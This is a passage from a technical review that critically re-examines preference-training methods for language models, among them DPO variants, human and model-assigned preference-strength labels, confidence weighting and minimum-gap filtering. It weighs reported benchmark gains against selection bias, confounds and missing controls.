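The best labelled version beat tuned DPO by 1.07 points on Gemma and 0.10 on Qwen, and lost by 0.61 on Llama and 1.34 on Mistral. The default ensemble, which a new user would presumably choose, trails tuned DPO on all three students with reported results. Its raw win rate, without the length correction, is higher on all three, but by less than a point.

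The main advantage He and colleagues claim is that a developer no longer has to search for a good beta. But a developer can also skip the search by using the common setting of 0.1. The run with that setting beats the ensemble on Qwen and Llama, trails it by 0.43 points on Gemma, and doesn't require 540,000 labels.

Preference training affected Mistral far more than the other models, and the gap labels gave their worst results on it. All nine labelled versions scored below plain DPO with a beta of 0.1.

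### Sixteen tries against three

He and colleagues picked the best version of each method by the same AlpacaEval scores that they report, which favours the method with more versions. Gemma's 16 labelled runs average 41.08%, the same as tuned DPO, with a standard deviation of 0.64 points. If labelled and ordinary runs were equally good and varied by that much, the best of 16 labelled runs would still beat the best of three ordinary runs by about 0.6 points on average, which is more than half of the lead on Gemma. Across the four students, 9 of the 54 labelled runs beat tuned DPO, and 8 of those 9 are on Gemma.

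The Gemma comparison may have another flaw. The paper states that all methods used the same batch settings, but its appendix lists two gradient-accumulation steps for DPO on Gemma and four for SP2DPO. If the appendix is right, the SP2DPO runs used batches twice as large and made half as many updates. That difference alone could shift the score by a point.

The choice of teacher and prompt also had no consistent effect. Qwen-Max with the comparator prompt produced the best of Gemma's labelled versions and the worst of Qwen's. Nine combinations of one teacher and one prompt were run on every student, so their rankings can be compared across students. The rank correlation is negative for five of the six pairs of students and averages −0.24. He and colleagues see this variation as a reason to combine teachers, but it would also be expected if the differences between labelled versions were mostly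 noise.

The ensemble beat random betas by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the teachers' betas are better than arbitrary ones. But a fixed beta of 0.1 beat random betas by 1.2 to 2.8 points, so varying beta by label may also do harm, though less than varying it at random.

The random betas also have a different distribution from the labelled ones, with an average of 0.165. A better control would shuffle the ensemble's betas among the pairs. The student would then train with the same set of betas, but a pair with a dangerous answer might get the beta meant for a pair that differs only in style. If the student did as well with the shuffled betas, the labels would have contributed only a good range of betas. He and colleagues did not run this test. They also did not try fixed betas below 0.1, although 0.1 was the best of the three fixed values they tried on Qwen and Llama.

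In the scheme's defence, AlpacaEval is a poor test of what the labels are for. It covers general requests, and its judge is a language model with the biases common to such judges. A student that made fewer dangerous or false statements might score only slightly higher on it. He and colleagues acknowledge that safety claims would need separate tests, which they have not run.

### Human strength labels

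Human labels of preference strength are a useful check on whether gap labels improve models. If training on the human labels did not help a model, a language model's imitation of them would be of little use.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin it had used for Llama 2's reward model because it helped less as the preference data grew. This may be because a large set of wins and losses already contains enough information to separate big differences from small ones. Meta still used the grades to filter out close pairs. In NVIDIA's comparison of losses, strength labels improved reward models by about a point and made no clear difference to DPO.

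The most favourable result for human strengths comes from UNM-DPO, the method of Khorasani and colleagues. It subtracts the strength label, m, from the student's lead, d, and divides the result by the prompt's predicted noise scale, q:

loss = −log sigmoid((d − m) / q)

Their final method, ULNM-DPO, also divides each response's log-ratio by its token count before computing the lead. They trained two Llama models on HelpSteer3 and used Skywork, a reward model, to score each trained model's responses against plain DPO's on 800 prompts. The margin of error is about 3.5 points.

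| Method | Uses strength labels | Wins against DPO, Llama 1B | Wins against DPO, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength as margin | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| SimPO | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| UNM-DPO | Yes | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| ULNM-DPO with q fixed at 1 | Yes | – | 56.6% |
| ULNM-DPO | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Strength labels helped little when they only set a margin or a soft target. For MMPO, Khorasani and colleagues tried four slopes for converting strength into a target probability, and the steepest did best. It gives targets of 0.90, 0.988 and 0.999 for the three grades, which makes it the closest of the four to ignoring strength. SimPO, which normalizes for length but doesn't use strength labels, beat all the strength-based methods on the larger model except the full ULNM-DPO.

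ULNM-DPO outperforms DPO by a large margin, with slightly shorter responses. The larger model also did better with ULNM-DPO on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1, where its length-controlled win rate was 21.6% against 16.4% for DPO. With q fixed at 1, the win rate was 17.8%, so most of the gain depends on the noise scale. On this model, adding the noise scale without length normalization improved the result in the table by only a point.

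The design is also more careful than SP2DPO's. Khorasani and colleagues chose the larger model's final version on 400 prompts, where it won 68.0% of the time, and confirmed it on 800 others. But they trained each model in the main comparison only once. The method also requires training five auxiliary models, which took 1,133 updates for Llama 8B, compared with 150 for the final student. The baselines did not get that extra computation.

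None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the strength labels. ULNM-DPO uses them twice, as the margin and to fit the noise scale, and the main experiments include no length-normalized run with strengths shuffled among pairs or set to the same value. There is also reason for caution about what the noise scale represents. In an earlier version, Khorasani and colleagues trained a network to predict annotators' disagreement from the prompt, but its predictions correlated at only 0.015 with the actual disagreement. A student trained with this nearly uninformative scale still beat DPO 54.4% and 55.1% of the time with two random seeds. The experiments on preferences over preferences raised a similar doubt, because some of that method's benefit survived with coin-flip verdicts.

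### Confidence from a much smaller model

The clearest evidence that weighting helps comes from confidence labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested whether a model far smaller than the student could supply them. They trained a model with 125 or 500 million parameters to score responses, using 30% of a preference dataset. The small model then labelled the other 70%, and each pair's DPO loss got this weight:

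weight = 2 × sigmoid(score difference) − 1

A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0, a pair whose scores differ by 1 has a weight of 0.46, and a pair whose scores differ by 3 has a weight of 0.91. The weight reflects how reliably raters prefer one response, not how much better that response is.

The small annotators agreed with the original labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs. Even so, students trained on their weighted labels did better than students trained on the original labels for the same pairs. The measure was how often a reward model scored the trained student above its own starting point. Averaged over three datasets, two students and three losses, this was 69.1% with weighted labels and 65.8% with the originals. (Afzali and colleagues call the originals human labels, but those in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4.)

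Part of this result may come from how it was measured. Before preference training, each student learned to imitate the responses that its own set of labels marked as chosen. The students therefore had different starting points, and a student with a weaker starting point can beat it more easily. Comparing the finished students directly with each other would avoid this problem.

Afzali and colleagues also report a gain over an earlier method that used a small model's labels without weights. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights either, because the earlier method trains its annotator differently, and its labels were right only 52% to 57% of the time.

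A fairer test keeps the same annotator and varies the weights. In one variant, the weight was sigmoid(score difference), which runs from 0.5 to 1, so even the most doubtful pair counted half as much as the clearest. This lowered a Qwen student's average score on three sets of HH-RLHF data from 72.7% to 69.4%. Giving doubtful pairs almost no weight therefore seems to help, at least when a third of the labels are wrong. Each result comes from a single run.

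Weighting also beat filtering. Over six comparisons, students averaged 72.3% with weights on all the pairs and 68.5% with only the 30% of pairs that had the highest confidence. Much of this difference comes from one comparison on the helpfulness data, where Qwen scored 70.8% with weights and 58.7% with filtering. Without it, the advantage of weighting shrinks from 3.8 points to 2.1. The filtered students also had less than a third of the data, so the result doesn't show that the exact weights matter among the confident pairs.

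### Raising the minimum gap

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues found in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026) that filtering by the size of the gap, instead of by confidence, made little difference. They reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, which trains a student in rounds. In each round, Llama 3.1 8B writes several responses to every prompt, and GPT-4o rates them, along with its own answer, from 0 to 6. Responses rated 5 or higher become chosen responses, and any response rated sufficiently lower can be paired with them as rejected. The student then trains on the pairs with DPO.

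Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum difference in rating from 1 to 5 points.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating, chosen | Average rating, rejected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The win rates, measured against GPT-4o's answers with GPT-4o as judge, span 2.4 points and show no steady trend. Each setting had one run, and the standard error of a raw win rate on this benchmark is up to 1.9 points, so the peak at 3 could easily be chance. The strictest filter discarded almost 99% of the pairs that the loosest one kept, without visibly lowering the win rate. The remaining 1,815 pairs fill fewer than 60 training batches, yet the student trained on them scored about 6 points above the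 untrained model's 31.7%.

Two explanations fit the sweep's results. The size of the gap may not matter much, or having fewer pairs may cancel the benefit of clearer ones. Training on the same number of pairs at each setting would distinguish them. The sweep also had no run without a minimum gap, but the method's original developers compared filtering with training on all pairs and found that filtering helped. Llama 3 and Direct Nash Optimization therefore both offer some support for excluding the closest pairs, but the sweep gives no reason to prefer a gap of 5 to a gap of 2.

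### Large gaps or moderate ones

Large and moderate gaps both have reasonable arguments in their favor. When the gap is large, the judge is more likely to have correctly identified the better response, and the student has a bigger improvement to learn from. But the student may already be able to tell the two responses apart, and it may rarely write anything as bad as the rejected one. A pair with a moderate gap is closer to the choices the student faces, although its label is less reliable.

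Earlier results also conflict. Olmo 3's developers came to see a large difference between the two responses as critical. But Kim and colleagues found that keeping only the UltraFeedback pairs with gaps above 2 points lowered their model's MT-Bench score, and nearly all of MADPO's gain came from giving close pairs more influence.

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure two different gaps. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, distinguish the explicit gap, which a reward model assigns to the pair, from the implicit gap, which is how strongly the student already favours one response. Earlier studies had recommended large explicit gaps or small implicit ones, and the two rules often conflict. Huang and colleagues therefore subtract one from the other:

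alignment potential = |explicit gap| − |implicit gap|

Suppose a clear pair has an explicit gap of 4 and an implicit gap of 3.5, a moderate pair has gaps of 2 and 0.2, and a close pair has gaps of 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.5, 1.8 and 0.2, so the student has the most left to learn from the moderate pair. If the student had not yet learned to separate the responses in the clear pair, that pair would score close to 4 and rank first. The most useful gap size can therefore change during training.

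Huang and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on the top 40% of pairs under each rule, and the pairs chosen by their combined score produced the best students. This is evidence that it helps to account for what the student has already learned. Labels like SP2DPO's cannot do this because the teacher assigns them without information about the student.

The two absolute values in the formula protect against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2, while the model being trained preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, this pair would score 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and become a top priority for training. With them, it scores only 0.7, and training skips the pair. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 recheck the top 10% of pairs under each formula, and it agreed with the reward model's labels more often when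 the formula used absolute values.

The same protection would discard some of the most important corrections. If a student strongly preferred the 9-gram dose of paracetamol and the reward model strongly preferred the 4-gram dose, the pair would also score close to zero. The formula doesn't distinguish a mistaken label from a mistaken student. A reliable judge could, and using a separate confidence label for this may be better than multiplying it by the magnitude.

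The score also depends on beta, because the implicit gap in DPO is beta times the log-ratio gap. The rule ranks pairs by the reward model's gap alone when beta is very small, and it ranks them by the student's gap alone when beta is very large. At the start of DPO training, every implicit gap is zero, so the rule again favours the largest explicit gaps.

### Gains from a better chosen response

Selecting pairs by gap size also changes the quality of the chosen responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, a pair with a gap of 3 points must have a chosen response rated at least 4, while a pair with a gap of half a point could have responses rated 1.5 and 1. A student model trained on pairs with large gaps may improve simply because it learns from better responses.

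*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) examined the two responses separately and found that the chosen one's quality matters most, while the rejected one's has a fairly limited effect. Intuitively, this is because raising the probability of a good response moves the student towards that response, while lowering the probability of a bad one frees up probability that can go to any other response, good or bad.

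The Direct Nash Optimization sweep is consistent with this finding. As the minimum gap rose from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by only 0.2 points for chosen responses and fell by 2.8 for rejected ones, and the win rate hardly changed. Replacing UltraFeedback's random rejected response with the worst one more than triples the gap, but mostly by making the rejected response worse. If the finding holds for UltraFeedback too, most of the added gap would do little to improve the student.

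Tsai and colleagues found that changing the supply of good answers had a larger effect than changing the margin. Removing GPT-4o's own answers from the candidates lowered the length-controlled win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, a drop almost three times the range of the margin sweep. In a separate comparison with answers from the older GPT-4, the win rate fell from 69.5% to 55.4%.

Several things weaken this evidence. GPT-4o's answers sometimes served as rejected responses too, so removing them changed both sides of the data. GPT-4o also judged the finished students and may have favoured those that had learned its style. The raw win rate barely moved, from 41.8% to 40.9%, and against the older GPT-4 it rose slightly. The loss appears only after the length correction, and the student trained with GPT-4o's answers wrote responses averaging 5,324 characters, twice as long as the other's. Tsai and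 colleagues have not checked whether the correction is accurate for responses of that length.

A strong model's answer is not always the better one. When Tsai and colleagues marked GPT-4o's answer as chosen in every pair, whatever its rating, the length-controlled win rate fell to 35.2%, lower than when they trained without GPT-4o's answers. In the later rounds, the student model's own responses had often received higher ratings than GPT-4o's. The ratings therefore seem to have helped by showing which response was better, while the minimum size of the gap made little difference.

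A direct test of gap size would keep the prompts and chosen responses fixed and change only the rejected ones. UltraFeedback allows this because it has four scored responses per prompt. A developer could build three training sets of equal size, pairing each best response with the second best in one set, the third best in another and the fourth best in the last. To test the gap labels separately, the developer could train on each set twice, once with the true gaps as margins or weights and once with the gaps shuffled among the pairs.
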